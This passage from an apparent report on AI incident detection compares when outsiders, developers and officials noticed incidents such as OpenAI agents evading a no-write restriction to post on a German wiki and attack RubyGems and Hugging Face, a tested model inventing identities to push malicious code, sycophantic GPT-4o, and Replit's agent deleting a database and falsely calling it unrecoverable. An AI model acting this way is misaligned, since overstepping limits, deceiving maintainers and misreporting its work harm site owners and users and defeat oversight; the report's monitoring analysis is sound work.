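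The method is also poorly suited to early warning. It compares whole periods, usually years, so it can miss a harm that rises and falls within one. The software that searches the databases leaves out the most recent three months by default, to allow for late reports. Misuse is especially hard to track because nobody reports most failed attempts, and the examples on AI-enabled cyberattacks and deepfake scams were both unclassifiable. Mengesha and colleagues accept that their method won't identify new kinds of harm, so somebody else has to notice a problem before an analyst can check whether it is growing.

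## Volunteers who traced runaway AI agents in 2026

Scans of public posts depend on users noticing and complaining about an AI system's misbehavior. The AI agents that covered a German wiki with messages in 2026 were running inside OpenAI, so there were no customers to complain. Independent researchers found the messages by searching for them, three months after the first one appeared. The wiki keeps dated records of its edits and visitors, so outsiders can estimate when OpenAI found out, which is rare for an AI incident.

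### From the first edit to the published report

The website, DseWiki, is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers that had received 20 edits in the previous decade. Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, used its records to work out what happened. Their best guess is that OpenAI gave the agents timed research tasks and meant them to read the web but not write to it. The agents got around that restriction and used the wiki to share answers. The researchers found about 18,000 posts by the agents.

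| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful edit |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator deletes their pages as spam |
| 16 June | Agents begin messaging each other, and the number of edits jumps |
| 21 June | Internet addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki for the first time |
| 22 June | The edits stop, apart from a few on 1 and 2 July |
| 26 June | 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visit on one day |
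| Late August | The researchers find the pages |
| 4 September | The researchers publish, and Reuters covers their report |

*OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) gives the date of the moderator's clean-up. By these dates, the moderator noticed a problem on 2 June, 19 days before OpenAI did on 21 June. The public found out on 4 September, 75 days after OpenAI. The researchers found the pages nine or ten weeks after OpenAI noticed the problem.

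Both leads depend on OpenAI having found out on 21 June, which is inferred. OpenAI's public statement did not mention when it had learned of the incident (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). The main evidence for 21 June is that the agents, which had made edits on 26 of the previous 30 days, stopped one day after the first visit. That could be a coincidence, since every test ends at some point. The 33 addresses on 26 June are harder to explain unless staff were sharing the link. If OpenAI only understood what it was looking at on 26 June, the moderator's lead grows to 24 days and OpenAI's lead over the public shrinks to 70. But OpenAI may have spotted the activity in its own logs before anyone there opened the wiki, in which case the moderator's lead was shorter than 19 days and perhaps didn't exist.

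Two anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Seetharaman and Satter (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*) that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. Four anonymous sources said that some of OpenAI's investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

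### Why the moderator's clean-up raised no alarm

On 2 June, little distinguished the agents' pages from ordinary wiki spam, so deleting them was the normal response. The agents had started by posting lists of links, as spammers do, and did not openly address each other until two weeks later.

The signs were much plainer by mid-June, when the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, more than 300,000 times the wiki's usual rate. Roughly half of them used names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anybody can choose a username, and a moderator could reasonably have taken these for a spammer's joke. The moderator was still deleting pages, and on 19 June an agent noticed this and began making backup copies. Reuters could not reach the wiki's operator for comment.

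It is also unclear whom the moderator could have told. Only someone who already believed OpenAI was responsible would have had reason to write to the company, and the legal reporting channels cover little short of death or serious damage. Wiki moderators might have been helped by a list like ProMED, where a doctor who sees a strange pneumonia can ask whether others have seen it too, but they had none. Helmut Leitner, a retired software developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, according to Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. If the people looking after those six had compared notes in June, they would probably have noticed the same strange posts on all of them.

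An attack on RubyGems, a site that distributes code written in the Ruby programming language, suggests that recognizing the agents was harder than noticing the attack. Trained people noticed it at once and raised a public alarm. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack*, the security company Mend's account of its own product, reports that Mend's scanner flagged more than 120 malicious packages on 11 May. The next day, according to Willison's *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (2026), a member of RubyGems' security team announced "a major malicious attack" and paused new registrations.

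Nobody publicly connected the attack to AI agents until 11 September, 122 days after the security team's announcement, when Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) published *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, which attributed it to agents inside OpenAI. Many of the packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the agents seemed to be working on research tasks like those on the wiki. Willison found the similarity between the tasks more convincing, and nobody outside OpenAI had that evidence in May. The agents had also tried to steal users' access keys, but Kitts and colleagues could not tell whether the attempt succeeded.

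### What OpenAI had told Congress and the EU

On 10 August, three weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representative Greg Casar and other members of Congress asked the company about such incidents. Among other things, they asked how many times its models had gained unauthorized access to the internet during training or testing. OpenAI replied on 31 August, four days before the researchers published. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company described its work on automatic shutdown but did not hand over the logs of the breach.

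The reply came closest to mentioning the wiki in a footnote. In a second letter on 2 September, Casar (2026) quotes the footnote as acknowledging "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" and complains that OpenAI declined to describe or count them. The dates fit the wiki, but nobody could have found the site from those words. The two reports on the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI and METR published on 26 August didn't explicitly mention the wiki either.

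On 9 September, five days after the researchers published their work, Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited it in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He asked when OpenAI had learned that its agents were using other sites and how it had failed to notice nearly 20,000 messages over several weeks. In a footnote, he cited a discussion thread on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, for the claim that still more sites were affected.

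It is much less clear whether the researchers knew before the European Commission. On 7 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report and was in close contact with the Commission, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Nolan adds that the Commission would not give the date of the report. If OpenAI filed it within 15 days of first visiting the wiki, the longest deadline in the EU's code of practice, the Commission knew by 6 July, 60 days before the public and well before the researchers found anything. If OpenAI filed it over the weekend after the Reuters story, the researchers were first. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, publicly asked whether OpenAI had answered the EU while stonewalling Congress, which outsiders cannot determine without the date.

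OpenAI explained itself in a 5 September statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces in full. The company said it had historically treated misalignment, its term for models acting against their developers' intentions, as a research matter to describe in technical publications. It considered the wiki incident similar to examples it had already published. The Hugging Face breach had damaged another company's security, so OpenAI handled it as a security incident and disclosed it the day after identifying its agents. OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment that doesn't look like a security incident, and promised a framework within weeks.

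This argument has some merit, since the known harm to the wiki was a few hours of someone's unpaid time and no US law clearly required a report. But a general remark in a technical document about agents using the internet in unintended ways does not help the owner of a particular website. Leitner said on 9 September that OpenAI had still not contacted him. The company could easily have written to him in June, whatever standard it later adopted for telling the public.

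### How the search began and spread

The Hugging Face attack, which was already public, prompted the researchers to look for traces that other agents might have left on the open web. They tried several methods, including asking an AI model, Kimi K3, what kinds of website such agents might be able to leave messages on. Its suggestions included early wikis. Unlike the MH17 crash, the attack gave them no place or date on which to focus their search.

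Not all of them were strictly volunteers. Sydney Von Arx runs Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, and Spencer Kitts was working for it under contract. Cormac Slade Byrd is a former quantitative trader who moved into AI research, and Thomas Larsen co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast. None had access to OpenAI's systems.

Several clues suggested that OpenAI was responsible. The edits came faster than a person could make them and dealt with the sort of narrow technical question that AI companies use in tests. Much of the traffic came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. The usernames were easy to fake. The visits from OpenAI's addresses were probably the best evidence, because a prankster would have found them hard to arrange. OpenAI's acknowledgement the day after publication confirmed that it was responsible.

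The researchers published almost the whole record, with personal details removed, and asked others to analyse it. Willison turned it into a searchable database the same day. Within a few hours, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent AI researcher in Germany, was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned. According to Axios, he had told his own AI agent to search the data for the odd names the agents gave themselves and the phrases they reused. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a Discord group that soon traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites.

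Other searchers also found traces on additional sites in the first week. Kenneth Russell DeGraff, a software developer who used to work for Congress, found them on at least 10. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a Californian nonprofit, counted 18 sites. Von Arx, whose group was adding up credible finds, reported 23 and warned that all such estimates were incomplete.

The volunteers mostly made small finds on obscure sites. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that agents made close to 30 edits between May and July to a site that a Massachusetts teacher had set up in 2008 for a high school chemistry course. Agents also exchanged more than 100 messages about Iowa cancer statistics on simple text-sharing sites. DeGraff found that agents had used other people's access keys to collect figures from a public FBI crime statistics site, but had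 not broken into any private FBI database.

Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups. Many had searched elsewhere for matching usernames or for strings of text from the German wiki that appeared at around the same time. Others looked for activity aimed at the same unusual questions. A shared username proves little, but an identical string, an unusual question and a matching date together are much harder to explain as coincidence. A similar combination of features linked the MH17 launcher to a convoy.

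Publishing the data on 4 September also made hoaxes easier, because anyone could then copy the agents' names and phrases onto another wiki. An edit made in June cannot have copied the dataset, so a find on a site with a reliable page history is more trustworthy than one identified by wording alone.

In all six sets of findings, the agents had used more than 10 additional sites. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because most of the searchers started from the same data and looked for the same writing habits, so they would have missed agents that wrote differently.

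Biologists have a method for estimating how many animals they have not seen, and the searchers could have borrowed it. If one group finds *a* sites, another finds *b*, and *m* sites appear on both lists, the total number is roughly

*a* × *b* / *m*.

If one group found 18 sites and the other found 20, with 12 on both lists, the formula gives an estimated total of 30. Together the groups would have found 26, so they would have missed about four. But the formula assumes the two searches are independent. Groups that look for the same phrases will find many of the same sites, which makes *m* too large and the estimate too low. A group that searched differently, for instance by looking for sudden bursts of editing on dormant wikis, would give a better idea of what the others had missed.

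### Which finds OpenAI or others confirmed

*Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm* (Deutscher, 2026) describes three more cases that Transluce, another AI safety nonprofit, reported later in September. The table sorts the main finds by the evidence that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

| Find | Researchers published | Who attributed it to OpenAI's agents |
|---|---|---|
| German wiki | 4 September | The researchers, then OpenAI |
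| 10 to 23 further sites | From 4 September | Independent researchers, for some of the sites |
| RubyGems | 11 September | Kitts and colleagues |
| Australian health statistics site | 23 September | Transluce, OpenAI and Australia's prime minister |
| Data USA, which presents US government data | 23 September | Transluce |
| University of New Mexico digital library | 23 September | Nobody |

The second row is the least certain. Axios reports that much of what Swarmchasers found had no independent confirmation and that volunteers had not traced most of the new sites to any company. Reuters could not verify each group's sites either. OpenAI said in its 5 September statement that its agents "wrote to several internet sites", but the German wiki was the only one it had specifically acknowledged. This makes the volunteers' general conclusion more credible but does not confirm any particular site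 on their lists.

At least two of the agents' page names on the wiki contain "DataUSA", which is some evidence for the attribution of the Data USA case.

The Australian case looks like the best confirmed of the later finds. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had gained access to the government's Medicare statistics portal. The agent downloaded unpublished statistics but no patient data. The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* dates the access to June. Albanese called OpenAI's months-long delay in disclosing it unacceptable, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI ‘agent’ hacked Australian public health service website* (2026). Transluce also published on 23 September, and OpenAI had already told the government by then, so the researchers were not ahead of this official body, at least in publication.

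OpenAI disclosed little in September before Albanese's announcement. On 9 September it said that a wider review had "not identified other activity matching the severity or scale of Hugging Face". It had probably already discovered the Australian access, since it waited about a month before telling the government. The statement may still have been accurate, because the Australian case was smaller, but it gave no hint that an agent had been taking unpublished data from a government. After Albanese's announcement, OpenAI acknowledged activity involving "several Australian government websites" and said its review was continuing.

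Two days later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported that journalists at Recorded Future News had examined archived copies of the site. They found that its code directed visitors to a part of the service that required no login, so the agent may not have had to bypass any access controls. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told Martin it was unclear whether this was a hack in the normal sense. The agent did obtain the data, so the discovery was not a false alarm, but Albanese may have been wrong to say that the agent got around repeated blocks. Neither OpenAI nor the government had released the logs needed to establish which account was right.

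In the first week of coverage, Reuters, Axios and Fortune did not mention any volunteer withdrawing a site they had found. This is only weak evidence that few sites were listed wrongly, because a volunteer who included an ordinary spammer's page by mistake would probably never have found out. The owners of the obscure sites that Reuters contacted did not reply, and OpenAI, which could have checked the lists against its logs, did not answer questions about how many sites its agents had used.

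### Hugging Face and the UK institute

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the breach of its systems, on 16 July. The main attack had begun on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data were affected. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July, and on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were the attackers. Hugging Face had also alerted the FBI before anyone knew where the attack came from (PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*), so an official body first heard about the incident from the victim.

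OpenAI had earlier warnings, though. Casar notes that its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that OpenAI let the tests continue both times. On 27 June, the staff who responded traced the unusual traffic to a test and decided they did not need to stop it. They had logs that the wiki's moderator lacked, but they made much the same mistake of taking something odd for something routine.

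Comparing how long it took to identify the agents in public shows how much those logs matter.

| Incident | First known outside notice | Public attribution to OpenAI | Gap | Who made the attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubyGems | 11 May, by Mend's scanner | 11 September | 123 days | Independent researchers |
| German wiki | 2 June, by the moderator | 4 September | 94 days | Independent researchers |
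| Hugging Face | 16 July or earlier, by the victim | 21 July | At least 5 days | OpenAI |

These are only three cases, and the Hugging Face breach was far more serious, so OpenAI had much more reason to investigate it quickly. But outsiders noticed the trouble promptly in all three. The long delays came afterwards, while nobody with access to the logs was telling the public the cause.

An alarm in June might have helped with Hugging Face. The moderator first deleted pages 36 days before the main attack, and OpenAI first visited the wiki 17 days before it. Von Arx and colleagues think the agents on the wiki were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, so shutting down the wiki agents would not have stopped the attack. A public scandal about agents writing to websites could have led OpenAI to take its own 27 June alert more seriously, but this is speculation.

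The UK AI Security Institute discovered its incident itself. In July it was testing how well agents could carry out cyberattacks, with internet access on and the developers' safety filters off. Across 122 runs with seven models, it identified 19 actions outside the intended scope, all in 10 of the runs, according to Stokel-Walker in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 invented online identities and pressed the maintainer of a real software project to approve malicious code.

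The institute had no monitoring designed to follow these tests live. It learned of the activity on 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and contained it within about an hour, according to OpenAI's account of outside evaluations. That hour is counted from detection, so it doesn't show how long the agents had already been active. The institute published its report in the first week of August, within 10 days of detection. The wiki incident took 75 days to become public, and did so only because outsiders had found it.

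This is a good result for an official body, but it is weak evidence of how well officials detect incidents at companies, because the institute was running the agents and so had the access that a developer normally has. A volunteer could hardly have seen the whole pattern first. However, the maintainer who protected the project by rejecting the code was also an outsider. A pushy stranger with bad code presumably looks like a familiar nuisance to a maintainer, just as the lists of links did to the wiki's moderator.

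### What the agents left on open sites

Although their record was unusually complete, the researchers did not know whether the agents' tasks were part of training or testing, or how so many agents had settled on the same forgotten wiki. The models' written reasoning might explain this, but it is internal to OpenAI. Some of the messages are also lost. DseWiki saves only edits longer than 64 characters, and another of the sites saves only those over 100, so shorter messages on deleted pages cannot be recovered. On a site that keeps no history, the moderator's clean-up would have destroyed all the evidence.

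No volunteer could have found the message board used by the Hugging Face attackers, because it was on OpenAI's own systems. About 1,200 agents coordinated on this improvised board, and some 700 of them took part in the attack. The wiki agents coordinated in much the same way, and were visible only because they happened to choose a public place.

There were probably many more incidents of this kind. Blumenthal's letter quotes an OpenAI employee who told *Time* magazine that internally "related incidents have been happening for a while". Casar asked OpenAI how often in the past year a model inside the company had acted outside its authorized limits, and how many of those events the company had disclosed to anyone. OpenAI answered neither question in its reply of 31 August, so we can't work out what share of such incidents the volunteers found.

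## Who noticed AI misuse and product faults first

Many AI incidents, unlike the messages on the German wiki, involve a product that people use, so the first witness may be a customer or the person in a manipulated photograph. Each case below has a date when somebody first noticed a problem and a date when somebody first acted on it. Acting often took longer than noticing.

### Complaints about a flattering chatbot

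OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, between Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users and endorsed almost anything they wrote. Users posted examples over the weekend, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025). In one screenshot, the chatbot encouraged a person who claimed to feel like "god" and a "prophet". Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* mentions another, in which it appeared to praise a user for coming off medication.

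Altman acknowledged the problem on Sunday 27 April. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff had spent the weekend watching usage data and user feedback. Users and the company therefore noticed the problem at about the same time, and the company acted within four days of starting the release, which is about as fast as a regulator could have acted.

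Before the update launched, a few of OpenAI's expert testers had already reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, or excessive flattery. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched it and later called this the wrong decision.

An outsider may also have noticed the fault early. Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s ‘Annoying’ Personality Is About to Change, According to CEO Sam Altman* reproduces a post from 18 April, six days before the release, that called ChatGPT "the biggest suckup I've ever met". Altman blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", so this user may have encountered a milder form of the same fault nine days before Altman acknowledged it. One post is weak evidence, though, and people often complain about chatbots. Another complaint that weekend concerned GPT-4.1,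 a different model. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance and gave little detail about it in the release notes, which made it harder for users to work out what had changed.

Users reported the model's sycophancy, but their ratings had probably helped cause it. During training, software scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to produce more like the high-scoring ones. For this update, OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

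The journalist Kelsey Piper guessed that people prefer flattering answers when comparing two side by side, but find them unbearable when every answer flatters. If that is right, complaints from people who had used the chatbot for a weekend could have revealed a problem that ratings of single answers could not. But users who believed the chatbot's praise had no reason to report it, so those most at risk were probably the least likely to complain.

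### A customer's missing database

Replit sells an AI agent that writes and runs software. In July 2025 the agent deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, during his 12-day experiment with it, although he had told it not to change any code. On 18 July he posted on X that the agent had gone "rogue" and shared screenshots in which it called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment", according to SFist (2025).

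Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July with a post that began "We saw Jason's post", which NDTV reproduces. He offered a refund and promised an investigation. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then separated customers' test databases from their live ones and improved the tools for restoring data. The customer was about two days ahead of the company's public response. The wording of Masad's reply suggests that the company learned of the deletion from X, even though the agent ran on Replit's own service.

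Lemkin was well known among software companies, which probably helped his complaint prompt a redesign. A customer with few followers might have lost just as much and written to the support desk without prompting one.

Lemkin's account was also more accurate than the agent's. The agent told him that the data could not be restored, but he recovered it himself. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in the news monitor, is dated 19 July, a day after Lemkin's post. Its machine-written explanation still refers to "permanent data loss", an exaggeration much like the one in the OECD's entry on the German wiki.

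### An agent's attack on a volunteer programmer

The scan of X described earlier gave its highest score to an agent that published a 1,100-word post attacking a programmer by name for rejecting its code. The programmer, Scott Shambaugh, is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting tool. The agent called itself MJ Rathbun and ran on the free OpenClaw framework. The post's web address, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, contains the date 11 February 2026.

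Shambaugh noticed the post at once. He had already identified its author as an AI agent, and he spent hours that day drafting a reply. Willison (2026) had linked to it by 12 February. Shambaugh admits he was unusually well prepared, because he had experimented with such agents himself. Someone without that experience might have thought an angry stranger had written the post.

Finding out who was responsible took longer. Shambaugh asked readers for help with the agent's public activity records, and one of them, Robert Lehmann, sent a spreadsheet that showed how to extract the data. According to The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the data showed activity at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, with the attack published eight hours in. A person could not have kept that up, so the pattern is good evidence that software was doing the work, though it does not show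 whether somebody had told the software to attack.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days, described the agent as a social experiment, and denied having ordered or read the attack. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a later post about the operator, Shambaugh put the odds that the agent had acted on its own at 75%. He gave 20% to an operator who directed or approved the attack and 5% to a human pretending to be an AI. These are one person's estimates, but the last possibility was worth considering. An early Tsinghua University study he cites estimated that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for agents. A faked incident could also have made money, because somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story going viral. Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists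 were more likely to have created it.

In this case, no developer had the usual advantage of complete logs, because the operator had switched between models from several companies. Each company might have seen only ordinary requests for code or text. The target and his readers therefore had a better view of the incident than any of these companies did. Only the operator could see more, and the operator kept the agent running for six days.

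Ars Technica's coverage then attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written, as he pointed out in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The site admitted that AI had invented them and withdrew the article. An incident database that relied on news stories could easily have copied the quotations before the article was withdrawn.

### Eight months of warnings about Grok

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns X. Anyone on X could reply to a photograph and ask Grok to alter it, and Grok would post the result publicly. Around the turn of 2026, users had it produce enormous numbers of sexualized images of women and children.

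People had complained about the same misuse in May 2025. On 6 May, *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot* (Gachie, 2025) described how Kenyan users had asked Grok to undress a woman in a photograph and others had protested. A Bellingcat researcher also noticed the practice, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* (Newcombe). Dozens of users appeared to be involved at that point. Grok would not show people entirely nude but would show them in lingerie or a bikini.

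| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 May 2025 | A Kenyan news site reports users' complaints |
| 28 December 2025 | Grok reportedly produces a sexualized image of two young girls |
| 31 December 2025 | Musk posts a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and requests surge |
| 2 January 2026 | India's IT ministry sends X a notice |
| 3 January 2026 | Malaysia's communications regulator sends its first notice |
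| 5 January 2026 | The UK regulator, Ofcom, contacts X |
| 8 January 2026 | X restricts image creation by Grok's account to paying users |
| 10–11 January 2026 | Indonesia and then Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January 2026 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| By 15 January 2026 | X announces a ban on requests to Grok's account for images of real people in revealing clothing |
| 26 January 2026 | The European Commission opens a formal investigation |

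The dates for India come from News On AIR (2026), for Indonesia from Fortune (2026), and for Malaysia from The Vibes' *MCMC temporarily blocks access to Grok* (2026). The UK and EU dates come from the regulators' own announcements, by Ofcom (2026) and by the European Commission in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The entry for 28 December is less certain. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) took the date from an "apology" that Grok wrote because a user asked for one, while xAI remained silent for days. In May, Grok had similarly told a South African activist that the incident showed a gap in "our safeguards" and that "we" were reviewing policies. Neither text is evidence that anyone at the company had noticed the problem. A researcher who mistook the May reply for a company statement would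 date xAI's acknowledgement about eight months too early.

The size of the outsiders' lead depends on when the incident is considered to have started. India issued its notice 241 days after the Kenyan report, and X introduced its first restriction 247 days after it. Counted from the surge on 31 December, India took two days and X took eight. Both starting points are defensible, because the flaw described in the May complaints was already harming a few women, and by January it was harming far more people.

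In *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found that Grok posted 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They cautiously estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, judged 65% of a random sample of 20,000 images to be sexualized, but its count included images of men and children.

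The nonprofit found 101 sexualized images of children in its sample and extrapolated to a total of more than 23,000. With only 101 cases, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, though the order of magnitude is not in doubt. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, refers to "at least" 23,000, which treats an estimate as a minimum.

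AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, was also measuring the problem before any of the regulators in the table had acted. It examined posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, according to Computer Weekly. It could count the images because Grok posted them in public. Collecting such data can still be legally risky. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over its collection of data from X, and although a court dismissed the suit, an appeal was pending in January 2026.

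### Why the Grok warnings took so long to work

X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, two people told The Washington Post for *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*. These warnings were about what users might do, so they don't count as detecting an incident. But they mean that X's own staff had described the risk to management before outsiders complained about it.

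The official channel failed in a different way. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and report on the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that X had produced three such reports without assessing Grok in any of them, and that one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the law required X to include Grok, because it was either part of X's service or a related system. The Commission is investigating that question. A regulator that relied on these reports would have had no warning of the surge.

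Regulators appear to have learned of the misuse the same way everyone else did. Ofcom cited "deeply concerning reports", and Fortune (2026) quotes another watchdog as saying it had noted public complaints. French prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X after lawmakers complained, according to Fortune's page on the early government responses. Once the misuse was front-page news, officials in several countries acted faster than X. It is hard to know whose pressure worked, because by 8 January X faced pressure from users, journalists and at least four governments or regulators at once.

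Reaching a decision is much slower. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open on 14 October, 275 days after it began, and Vergnolle describes the EU case as undecided in December. But Ofcom used its formal powers to find a problem outside the scope of the public reports, which was that users who had not proved their age could, in certain circumstances, still open pornography that X was supposed to restrict. X fixed this immediately after Ofcom raised it.

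X's restrictions in January applied to Grok's public account, but Conger and colleagues report that Grok's separate app and website still let users generate sexual content in private. The people who had been counting misuse could not see any that moved there.

### Espionage that only the developer could see

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using the agent to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. The operators had divided the work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm.

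Over about ten days, Anthropic investigated, closed the accounts, warned affected organizations and contacted the authorities. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after it first detected the activity. Officials therefore knew about seven weeks before the public, but only because Anthropic had told them.

Volunteers probably could not have found this misuse of Claude first. A victim's security staff might have noticed an intruder, but an intrusion run by an AI agent can look much like one run by people with ordinary hacking tools. The evidence that Claude was doing the work was in Anthropic's conversation records. In the Grok case, by contrast, the request, the image and the product's name all appeared in the same public thread.

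Private evidence also makes the developer's account hard to check, whereas Bellingcat's readers could compare the dents in a missile launcher for themselves. Security researchers complained that Anthropic's report left out technical details that other defenders would need to look for the same group, such as the addresses and files the attackers had used. Outsiders could not confirm the attribution to China or establish how much of the work Claude had done.

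### Invented citations in court files

Some harms become visible only after someone uses an AI system's output outside the product. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for precedents may receive cases that do not exist and cite them in court. The developer can see the question and answer in its logs, but not the court filing.

Opposing lawyers are best placed to notice when a brief cites cases invented by AI, because they have a reason to look up every case. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit in New York, a passenger's lawyers filed a brief with invented cases on 1 March 2023. Two weeks later the airline's lawyers told the court that they could not find several of them. Checking was easy because real cases appear in legal databases. The judge fined the passenger's lawyers in June.

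Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, began collecting such cases in a public database in 2025, and within a year it listed several hundred. He includes decisions in which a court found, or at least implied, that somebody had relied on material an AI system invented. A judge therefore knew about each case before Charlotin did, but Charlotin contributed the total. Courts deal with one filing at a time, and apparently no official count existed for judges or bar associations to consult.

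His method gives the database much higher precision than a scan of social media, because a judge has already looked at each case. The database's sensitivity is probably low, since it misses false citations that nobody checks and those that lawyers quietly withdraw before the judge rules. The total may also rise because judges have learned what to look for.

### Public outputs and private logs

The table compares the first known notice by an outsider with the developer's first known action. It excludes Charlotin's database because that covers many separate incidents.

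| Case | First outside notice | Developer's first action | First official step | Gap between outsider and developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | 18 April 2025 or the weekend of 26–27 April | 27 April 2025 | None known | At most 9 days |
| Replit deletion | 18 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | None known | 2 days |
| Matplotlib attack | 11 February 2026 | None known | None known | No date to compare |
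| Grok, early complaints | By 6 May 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 2 January 2026 (India) | 247 days |
| Grok, surge | 31 December 2025 | 8 January 2026 | 2 January 2026 (India) | 8 days |
| Claude espionage | None known before 13 November 2025 | September 2025 | September 2025, after Anthropic's warning | Developer first, by about 2 months |

Outsiders noticed problems early when the output was public or the person harmed could recognize what had happened. Lemkin could see that his database was gone, and Shambaugh could read the attack on him. Outsiders lagged behind when the evidence was in private logs. Deliberate misuse can be public or hidden. People who used Grok to humiliate women did so in public, sometimes as a joke, while spies had good reason to hide their activity.

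The gaps do not all measure the same thing. For Replit, the two days probably include the time the company took to find out. For Grok, the complaints were public and X's own staff had described the risk, so most of the 247 days look like a failure to act, and faster detection would not have helped much.

These cases don't show how often outsiders notice first, because they were chosen from those that became known. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents, 100 of them in public view and 900 in private logs. Outsiders notice 60 of the public ones. Developers detect 300 of the private ones but publish only five. Nobody notices the other 640. Outsiders would then be first in 92% of the 65 published cases, but in only 17% of the 360 incidents that anyone noticed.

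The numbers are invented, but companies choose which cases go into their threat reports, and they can't report campaigns they failed to detect. The same selection also hides some outsiders who noticed problems early. Few people would now look up the date of the Kenyan complaints about Grok if a worldwide scandal had not followed.

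## Proposals for decentralized reporting and monitoring

Several research groups have proposed reporting channels for people like the Kenyan users who complained about Grok or the moderator who deleted the agents' messages from the German wiki. Some would pool complaints about one product and look for a pattern, while others would send a single report to every company it concerns. A few exist as pilots or demonstrations, but most have not been built.

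### Pooling complaints about one system

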